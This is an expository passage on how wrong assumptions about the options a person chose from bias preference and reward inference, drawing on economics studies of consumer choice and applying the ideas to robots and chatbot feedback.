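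DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz developed a test for this problem in *Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*. To use it, the researcher needs to know which real alternatives exist, but not which one each person had in mind when answering "none". *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* applies a model of this kind to a survey about tourism infrastructure and finds that overlooking real alternatives can noticeably bias the estimated value of a product. It adds that the problem is most likely when a survey lets people decline to buy instead of forcing them to pick a listed product.

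A robot can make the same mistake with its off switch. If it assumes the person can only press the switch or do nothing, it will treat the person moving the vase out of its way as doing nothing.

### When a recommender chooses the options

Online shops and booking sites show people options that suit their tastes. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) show in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* that this can mislead a model that fits one set of preferences to everyone, even when the data record exactly what each person was choosing from. They call this problem choice set confounding.

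In their example, a quarter of people are cat people and the rest are dog people. Everyone picks their favourite kind of pet 75% of the time and the other kind 25% of the time, and nobody picks a fish. Cat people usually see only cats and dogs, while dog people usually see fish as well.

| | Cat and dog on offer | Cat, dog and fish on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cat people who see this set | 75% | 25% |
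| Share of dog people who see this set | 25% | 75% |
| Observed share choosing a dog | 50% | 70% |
| Share choosing a dog if everyone saw this set | 62.5% | 62.5% |

People choose dogs more often when a fish is also an option because someone who is shown a fish is probably a dog person. The fish doesn't make dogs more attractive to anyone. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if each person follows the Boltzmann rule. The bias can't arise if everyone has the same preferences, or if the options people see are unrelated to what they like.

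#### Correcting for the recommender

One remedy is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to choices from sets that the person was unlikely to see:

weight = 1 / (number of different sets × probability that someone like this sees this set)

In the pet example, a dog person who sees only a cat and a dog gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.25), or 2, and a cat person who sees the same set gets 2/3. After weighting, dog people make up 75% of those choosing from this set, as they do in the whole population, and the share choosing a dog rises from 50% to the correct 62.5%.

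The method requires that the learner know the personal details the recommender used and that everyone have some chance of seeing every set. Another remedy is to put personal details into the reward function itself, but those details must then capture all the relevant differences in people's tastes. For example, the length of someone's hotel stay may help explain what a website showed them without fully explaining what they like.

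#### Commuters and hotel guests

Tomlinson and colleagues first looked at two surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. Researchers often use these data to show that the available options change what people want. A model with such effects fit significantly better than one without them (p < 10⁻¹⁰), but the improvement was no longer significant once the models included personal details (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

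The people who prepared the data from these surveys partly guessed the choice sets. They assumed, for example, that walking was an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. These rules make each person's assumed options depend on circumstances that also affect their preferences. They could also wrongly rule out walking for a keen walker who lives five miles from work.

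The researchers then studied hotel bookings on Expedia, treating each page of search results as a choice set. They used details such as party size to estimate how likely each customer was to see a given set. Using these estimates to weight the data made people look much less averse to high prices in all four models. This makes sense if Expedia mostly shows people hotels they would like. People tend to choose the cheapest of several suitable hotels, but they wouldn't necessarily choose a cheap hotel in the wrong part of town.

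The four models also fitted the weighted data much better, by about 15 times the difference in fit between the simplest model and the most complex one. But weighting changes how much each choice counts, so a better fit doesn't prove that the correction is right. A proper check would need bookings by people who saw randomly chosen hotels, which the researchers didn't have. Weighting also can't help if people never scroll to the bottom of the page.

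They could run that check in a simulation. As the recommender tailored the options more closely to people's tastes, uncorrected models became better at predicting choices among the recommended options and worse at predicting choices from random sets. A developer who tests a model only on more data from the same website could therefore see its predictions improve while its estimates of people's preferences get worse.

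A personalised choice set can also be useful evidence. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped customers of an online shop by the products they had viewed, ignoring what they bought, and fitted a separate model to each group. These models explained purchases much better than models fitted to random groups, and better than a standard method that infers customer types from purchases alone.

### An omitted shop that reverses a sign

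An omitted option can cause larger errors when only some kinds of people have it. Campbell shows this with a simulation based on data about 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets. In the simulation, richer people mind high prices less. The richer half of the markets has a speciality shop, which sells a sweeter version of every cereal at the same price. A researcher who doesn't know about the shop records its customers as buying no cereal.

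| | True value | Estimate without the speciality shop |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of price | −18.09 | −12.50 |
| How income changes the effect of price | +13.96 | −2.36 |

The second row changes sign, so the researcher concludes that richer people mind high prices more. Ordinary shops sell less cereal in rich markets because their customers have gone to the speciality shop. The model doesn't include that shop, so it can account for the low sales only by treating rich people as put off by the price.

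McFadden's sampling result doesn't prevent the error here, because the missing purchases are still in the data as decisions not to buy. Campbell's model has no separate constant for each market. Adding one might not correct the error, because the speciality shop attracts rich and poor customers in the same market to different degrees.

The example is extreme. With the simulation's weight on sugar, each sweeter cereal outsells the ordinary version by about 3.4 to 1, so the researcher misses roughly three-quarters of the cereal sold in rich markets. In Campbell's less extreme simulations with real car data, leaving out luxury brands often changed the estimated response to a car's own price by 20–30%, even when the model was otherwise perfect.

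### What changes when a learner acts on the reward

As in the peanut example, mistaking an overlooked product for a disliked one harms a shopping assistant's recommendations more than an economist's sales forecasts.

But a large error in an economic estimate can have little effect on a robot's choices. In the lake example, the model undervalued clean water by a third. A robot that books trips using this estimate still picks the right lake whenever the fee is below $27 or above $40. Between those fees, it wrongly books the polluted lake, and the visitor loses up to $13 compared with using a robot that knows the true value. If a wrong choice set shrinks every weight by the same proportion, a robot that picks the best option still makes the same choices, but an economist's forecast of how many customers would switch brands could be badly wrong.

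A reversed sign matters to both. An assistant that learned from Campbell's cereal data would try hardest to save money for the people who care least about saving it.

The size of the errors also depends on how many people the data covers. A household robot that learns one person's reward from that person's choices avoids choice set confounding, provided their tastes don't shift along with the options they see. But it lacks the variety of a large market, where some buyers know about products that others miss.

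Steering a robot arm is a different task from recalling dinners, and people's hands may limit what they can demonstrate more than their memory does. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the figure of two to four options to robot demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues' design could be adapted to test this, with one group choosing from a display of possible paths and another demonstrating a path unaided.

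## Detecting or estimating the set a person chose from

The simplest way to detect a wrong choice set, and the one Freedman and colleagues rely on, is to watch for choices outside C_R, the set the learner assumed. But this can only reveal that C_R is missing an option. When C_R contains everything the person could do plus some extra options, as in classes A2 and B2, every choice the person makes is in C_R, so this check never detects the error.

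Extra options leave weaker evidence because the person never takes them. In the peanut example, with a beta of 2, even a packaging lover who sees both packets should buy the plain one on 11.9% of visits, so the chance of 30 flashy purchases in a row is only 2.2%. After 30 such purchases, the robot is practically certain that the person is a packaging lover, but it has good reason to doubt its whole model.

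This works only because the robot's list of possible rewards is so short. If the list included a reward function that assigns −10 to the plain packet, that function would explain all 30 purchases. A more flexible reward model therefore makes it harder to notice that the choice set is wrong.

### Asking the person

The robot could also ask the shopper whether they saw the plain packet. If they say no, its belief should go back to 50%. Asking also draws their attention to the packet, so the robot knows what they are choosing from next time. If they then buy the plain packet, the robot can be 88% sure they are a peanut lover.

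A robot can't ask about every path across a room, so it should ask about the options that most affect its conclusion. In the coffee example, the robot's assumption about whether the joystick user could keep the cup level determined whether it concluded that they wanted to spill the coffee. Asking "Can you carry the cup without spilling?" would be more useful than asking many questions about clumsy paths that nobody would want.

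Economists already collect data on which options people consider. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) mention studies that surveyed people about which products they had considered, and one that tracked eye movements. They caution that eye tracking measures where people look, which isn't the same as what they consider. A shopper may look at a product without ever thinking of buying it. Researchers should therefore use eye-tracking data to estimate the chance that someone considered a product.

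### Averaging over possible sets

A learner that has only a probability for each possible choice set can average over them:

P(c | theta) = sum over every possible set C of P(C) × P(c | theta, C)

In *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets*, Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano (2019) call a model "consider-then-choose" when a customer first draws a set of products and then picks from it. Crawford and colleagues trace this approach to a 1977 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

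Suppose the robot assigns probability 1 to the shopper having noticed the flashy packet and 0.3 to their having also noticed the plain one. A packaging lover then buys the flashy packet with probability 0.3 × 0.881 + 0.7 × 1, or 96.4%. A peanut lover buys it with probability 0.3 × 0.119 + 0.7 × 1, or 73.6%. One purchase therefore raises the robot's belief in "packaging lover" from 50% to 57%, instead of to the 88% it would reach if it assumed the shopper had noticed both packets.

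What the robot should believe after more purchases depends on whether the shopper looks at the shelf afresh each time.

| What the robot assumes about the plain packet | Belief in "packaging lover" after 1 flashy purchase | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper always notices it | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 30% chance of noticing it on each visit | 57% | 69% | 94% |
| 30% chance that they know about it, the same on every visit | 57% | 56% | 53% |

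In the last row, the belief moves back towards 50%. Even a packaging lover who knew about both packets would probably have bought the plain one at least once in ten visits, so a long run of flashy purchases suggests that the shopper doesn't know about the plain one. If that's true but the robot assumes that the shopper looks afresh on each visit, averaging only makes the robot reach the wrong conclusion more slowly.

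The calculation also assumes that what people notice is unrelated to what they want. Crawford and colleagues describe this kind of assumption as ubiquitous in applied work. Suppose instead that peanut lovers look for big packets and notice the plain one 60% of the time, while packaging lovers never notice it. If the two types are equally common, the average is still 30%, but one purchase of the flashy packet should now raise the belief to 68%.

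#### Too many sets

The number of possible sets roughly doubles with each extra option. Ten products have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and 30 products have more than a billion. The usual shortcut is to give each option its own chance of being noticed, φ, independently of the others:

P(C) = [product of φ over the options in C] × [product of (1 − φ) over the options not in C]

With 30 products, the learner then has to estimate 30 numbers instead of a billion. It still has to sum over all the sets, but it can approximate the sum with a random sample of them, as Goeree did in the study of computer sales. Past choices also rule out some sets. If a shopper has bought four of ten products and their choice set hasn't changed, only the 64 sets that contain all four are possible.

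Treating each option's presence in the choice set as independent may be a fair approximation for products on a shelf. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite a laboratory experiment in which independence could explain the pattern of what people considered. It is much less plausible for demonstrations, where one limitation can rule out a whole group of paths. Suppose there are ten ways to carry a cup level, and a 50% chance that the user can manage all of them and a 50% chance that the user can manage none. A robot that gives each path its own independent 50% chance will calculate a 99.9% chance that the user could have managed at least one, so it will infer much the same as if it had assumed that the user could carry the cup level.

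### Repeated choices by the same people

A learner that sees only sales from a single unchanging shelf can't infer how likely people are to notice each option, because low sales could mean either that few people saw an option or that few liked it. Economists have found several kinds of extra data that can help, though each works only under certain assumptions.

One kind is a record of several choices by each person. Suppose the plain packet makes up 10% of peanut sales. Everyone might notice it and buy it 10% of the time, or only 20% of shoppers might notice it and buy it half the time. Total sales are the same in both cases, but if 1,000 shoppers each buy peanuts three times, their records would show fewer people buying the plain packet in the second case, and more people buying it repeatedly.

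| Plain packets bought in three visits | Shoppers, if everyone notices it | Shoppers, if 20% notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 825 |
| 1 | 243 | 75 |
| 2 | 27 | 75 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 |

*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2025) uses differences like these to estimate how common each choice set is and how people choose within it. The method doesn't require the Boltzmann rule, and it allows people with different choice sets to have different tastes. It requires at least three choices from each person, and each person's choice set must stay the same across those choices.

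Three choices are enough only if there are few possible sets. This is the case when the sets are nested, so that each one contains all the smaller ones. For example, a cyclist can reach every restaurant a pedestrian can, and a driver can reach every restaurant a cyclist can. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Discrete Choice and Welfare Analysis with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), gives the example of shoppers who scroll down the same online catalogue and stop at different points. If any combination of options is possible, the proof requires 2n + 1 choices per person, where n is the number of options, so ten options require 21 choices. Computing time is also a limit. Aguiar and Kashaev report that their procedure takes less than a minute with five options but about six hours with ten.

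People who teach robots might have roughly nested choice sets, since an expert can usually do whatever a novice can. But novices improve with practice, so a person's set may grow between their first demonstration and their third.

The method also assumes that people sometimes choose each option in their set. In practice, Aguiar and Kashaev treat an option as missing from a set if people with that set choose it less than 1% of the time. The method needs this assumption to distinguish options people didn't see from options they disliked. The right-hand column of the table would look the same if everyone noticed the plain packet but 80% of shoppers couldn't stand it, and the method would wrongly classify those shoppers as not having considered it. A robot that relied on this result would keep pointing out the packet to shoppers who had already rejected it.

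### Responses to price changes

Price changes can reveal inattention even without a record of each person's choices. If everyone considers every product, standard models predict that raising A's price by a dollar moves as many customers from A to B as cutting B's price by a dollar does. A difference between the two suggests that some customers didn't consider every product.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show how inattention can break this symmetry. Many people stay with their current insurance plan without looking at any others. A price cut on another plan doesn't affect them because they don't see it, but a rise in their own premium may prompt them to look around.

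Suppose 10,000 people start with the same plan. Of these, 2,000 compare it with a rival plan, and half of those choose the rival. Raising the first plan's price by $1 sends 60 more people to the rival, while cutting the rival's price by $1 attracts only 10. The difference of 50 must be people who started comparing plans because of the price rise. Dividing it by the rival's 1,000 customers shows that the number of people comparing plans grew by 5%, from 2,000 to 2,100. In general, for small price changes,

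proportional growth in attention = [rival's gain when the first plan's price rises − first plan's loss when the rival's price falls] / rival's customers

This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would start comparing plans if their own became expensive enough, and add up the changes from there. If attention follows a particular S-shaped curve as the price rises, data at two prices are enough.

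#### A test with known choice sets

An extension of the method covers products that people notice one by one. It was tested on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from goods sold at the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods, and expensive goods appeared more often. The researchers then estimated how much each extra dollar reduced a product's appeal.

| What the model used | Estimated effect of a dollar |
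|---|---|
| Choices, assuming that students saw all ten goods | −0.05 |
| Choices, estimating what students saw | −0.16 or −0.20, depending on the estimation method |
| Choices and the goods actually on screen | −0.17 |

The model in the first row estimated that students hardly minded high prices, because they often bought expensive goods. The models in the second row came close to the correct estimate without data on what was on screen. The students' tastes were real, but a computer generated the screens using the same model of independent noticing that the method assumes, which made accurate estimates easier.

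#### When the method fails

The method can detect inattention only if attention depends on price or some other feature that varies. A shopper who never looks at the bottom shelf, whatever the prices there, causes no asymmetry. The method will also attribute to inattention asymmetries with other causes, such as people minding an extra dollar more on one product than on another. Some of these mistakes can be detected from the data. With ten products, there are 45 pairs to check for asymmetry but only ten unknown rates of change in attention, so the pairs may give inconsistent estimates of those rates.

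Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied the method to Medicare's prescription drug plans, where more than 90% of people stick with the plan they have. The estimates suggest that many of these people weren't paying attention. If they had compared all the plans, moving them to cheaper ones would be pointless, because they would just switch back. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would do almost no good on average, because getting used to a new plan is itself a burden, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

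A robot could look for the same asymmetry by changing the task, for instance by making one route longer and then another shorter. Measuring the difference would take many demonstrations, so this is more realistic for a company with thousands of users than for a robot in one home.

### Comparing a purchase with earlier ones

A learner that only has to estimate the reward can avoid estimating the whole choice set by comparing each choice with a few options that the person definitely had, such as things they have bought before. Some of the sets that Crawford and colleagues first built this way didn't meet McFadden's condition for safe samples. Their 2022 correction fixed this by requiring that every purchase history in the comparison would have led the learner to make the same comparison.

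Suppose a shopper buys the flashy packet on one visit and the plain one on the next. The learner can safely compare this with buying them in the opposite order. It can't also include buying the flashy packet twice, because a shopper who did that would have revealed only one option, and the learner would have made a different comparison. If the plain packet was discounted on the second visit, the order is evidence that the shopper cares about price, but not of which packet they like better, because both orders include one of each.

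Another version of the method can learn this from longer histories. It ignores any purchase that is new to the shopper and compares each repeat purchase with everything they had bought before. If a shopper buys a flashy item, then a plain one, then the plain one again, it ignores the first two purchases and treats the third as a choice of plain over flashy.

This version assumes that options stay available once someone has bought them. If the shop stops selling the flashy packet, the learner will wrongly treat each later purchase of the plain packet as a rejection of the flashy one. If a shopper only ever buys the flashy packet, the learner has nothing to compare it with and learns nothing, which is the correct result for the original peanut shopper.

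Crawford and colleagues applied the corrected method to purchases of chocolate bars, which cost 58 pence on average. The average effect of price was −1.74 when they assumed that people considered the full list of products, −0.78 when they limited the set to past purchases, and −0.60 when they limited it to purchases from the previous year. A typical increase in advertising appeared to make a bar worth 52.5 pence more to buyers when they assumed the full list, but only 25.9 pence more when they used the previous year's purchases.

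Comparing the estimates from the full list and a smaller safe set can test the full list even though the true values are unknown. If the full list and the rest of the model are right, the two estimates should differ only by random noise. For 66% of the people in the sample, the two price estimates differed significantly (p < 0.01). The test can detect extra options that no single choice would reveal, but it can't prove that they caused the difference. The estimates could also differ because the Boltzmann rule is wrong, for example when some bars are close substitutes.

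### Assuming only a minimum number of options

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* assumes much less about how people come to consider some options and not others, and allows this to depend on their tastes. It requires only that everyone considers at least a known minimum number of options, which must be two or more. As a result, it usually gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

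Suppose a canteen serves curry, soup and salad, and everyone considers at least two of the dishes and takes the one they like best of those. Nobody then takes their least favourite dish, so if 20% of people take the salad, at most 80% can like it least. But these shares don't reveal how many people like each dish most. If 70% take the curry, it could be everyone's favourite, because the other 30% may not have considered it, or nobody's, because everyone who took it may have failed to consider a dish they like better.

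The range can be much narrower when a single trait determines how people rank all the options. The paper applies the method to car insurance, where a household's attitude to risk determines which deductible (the part of a claim the household pays itself) suits it best. The model can explain the deductibles that households chose only if more than three in four households had limited choice sets. Economists who assume that everyone considers every deductible may therefore overestimate how much people dislike risk.

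However, even a minimum of two is too many for the peanut shopper, who considered only one packet. The shelf held only two packets, so a robot that assumed a minimum of two would repeat the original mistake of assuming that the shopper had considered both.

### Showing people the options

A system can avoid much of this guesswork by showing people what to choose from. When a chatbot developer displays two replies and asks which is better, the learner has an exact list of the options. But people may not consider all the options shown. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl made students spend at least ten seconds on each screen so that they would be more likely to consider every product. Someone comparing two long chatbot replies may read one carefully and skim the other. Even with an exact list, a learner can also go wrong by counting near-duplicates separately, as Xu and colleagues found with repeated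 answers.

Each comparison also conveys little information, so researchers are interested in combining comparisons with other feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They used these to train agents to walk, drive and control a robot arm, and found that all six types could be competitive.

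The learner knew both options in comparisons, but the researchers had to supply the rejected alternative for demonstrations. They used random behaviour, which worked better than other imperfect attempts. This fits the earlier finding that adding bad options to the assumed set is safer than adding good ones. But the demonstrations came from highly trained agents, so the experiments didn't test demonstrators who can't do the task well.

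#### Hidden options in chatbot feedback

Chatbot users can also edit a reply, ask for a new one or reject both replies they are shown. In each case, the learner has to estimate which other options the user considered.

Suppose a reply contains a wrong date and leaves out an important caveat, and a user corrects only the date. If the learner compares only the old and new versions, it infers that the date matters. If it assumes the user considered every possible edit, it also infers that the user probably doesn't care about the caveat. For example, if adding the caveat is worth 1 to users who care about it and 0 to everyone else, and beta is 2, the learner's estimate of the probability that this user cares falls from 50% to 19%. If the user never noticed that the caveat was missing, the estimate should have stayed at 50%. A developer could reduce this problem by asking users whether they had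 checked the whole reply.

A user who asks for a new reply is comparing the current one with one they imagine. Two people might both value the current reply at 5, but if one expects the next to be worth 7 and the other expects 4, only the first has a reason to ask for it. A learner can mistake this difference in expectations for a difference in tastes.

Someone who answers "neither" when asked to choose between two chatbot replies may be comparing both with their own draft or with another chatbot's answer. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* found a similar problem in surveys that let people decline to buy. Forcing people to pick one keeps these outside options from affecting the answer, but then the learner can't tell whether the chosen reply was good or just less bad than the other.

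Metz and colleagues simulated all the feedback in their experiments and didn't train any language models, so their results can't show how much these hidden options distort language model training.

### Learning from people whose wants are known

The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* doesn't use a choice set. Researchers train a neural network to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples for which they already know the reward, and then apply it to people whose rewards they don't know. One part of the network condenses several trajectories into a summary of the task. The other part uses this summary to predict the reward of any situation the robot might be in.

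In the supermarket example, the researchers would start with shoppers known to be packaging lovers or peanut lovers. If shoppers noticed the plain packet 30% of the time, 96% of the packaging lovers and 74% of the peanut lovers would buy the flashy one. With equal numbers of each, a network trained to predict a shopper's type would give a buyer of the flashy packet a 57% chance of being a packaging lover. Averaging over choice sets gives the same answer, but with the network the researchers would not have to build in the assumption that shoppers overlook things.

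The paper proves that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it observes. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task; a person could point at what they want, for example. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the method inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

The proof applies only if new people behave like the people in the training examples. If another shop puts the plain packet at eye level, where everyone notices it, the network will still output 57% when the right answer is 88%. A designer with an explicit model of the choice set could fix this by changing the chance of noticing the packet from 30% to 100%.

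The training examples may also be hard to get. Researchers can give people a goal and watch how they pursue it, but people may notice different options when the goal is their own.

### Inferring what a person couldn't do

If a robot knows what someone is trying to do, it can also work out what they are unable to do. It could do this by adapting constraint inference, which Scobee and Sastry used to find states and actions that are off limits.

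Suppose the learner expects the person to choose from some group of options with probability p, but they never do in n demonstrations. By the factorisation of the Boltzmann rule, removing that group from C_R multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by

1 / (1 − p)^n

For example, a robot might ask a joystick user to carry a cup without spilling, and expect a 60% chance that they keep it level in each demonstration. If they tilt it in all five, removing the level paths from the assumed choice set makes the demonstrations 98 times as likely. Removing an awkward path that had a 1% chance makes them only 1.05 times as likely. The evidence that an option was missing is therefore strongest for options the person would have liked to take, which are also the most harmful to include by mistake.

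As with forbidden states, the robot should remove only the options that make a large difference to the fit. It could then use the smaller set to interpret demonstrations of tasks where it doesn't know the reward, provided the person has the same limits in those tasks.

A robot that estimates the set a person chose from also has to keep the person's limits separate from its own. Researchers often use constraint inference to find rules that the robot should follow too, such as staying away from an open stairwell. If a user tilts a cup because they have trouble with the joystick, a robot that treated this trouble as such a rule would tilt the cup as well.
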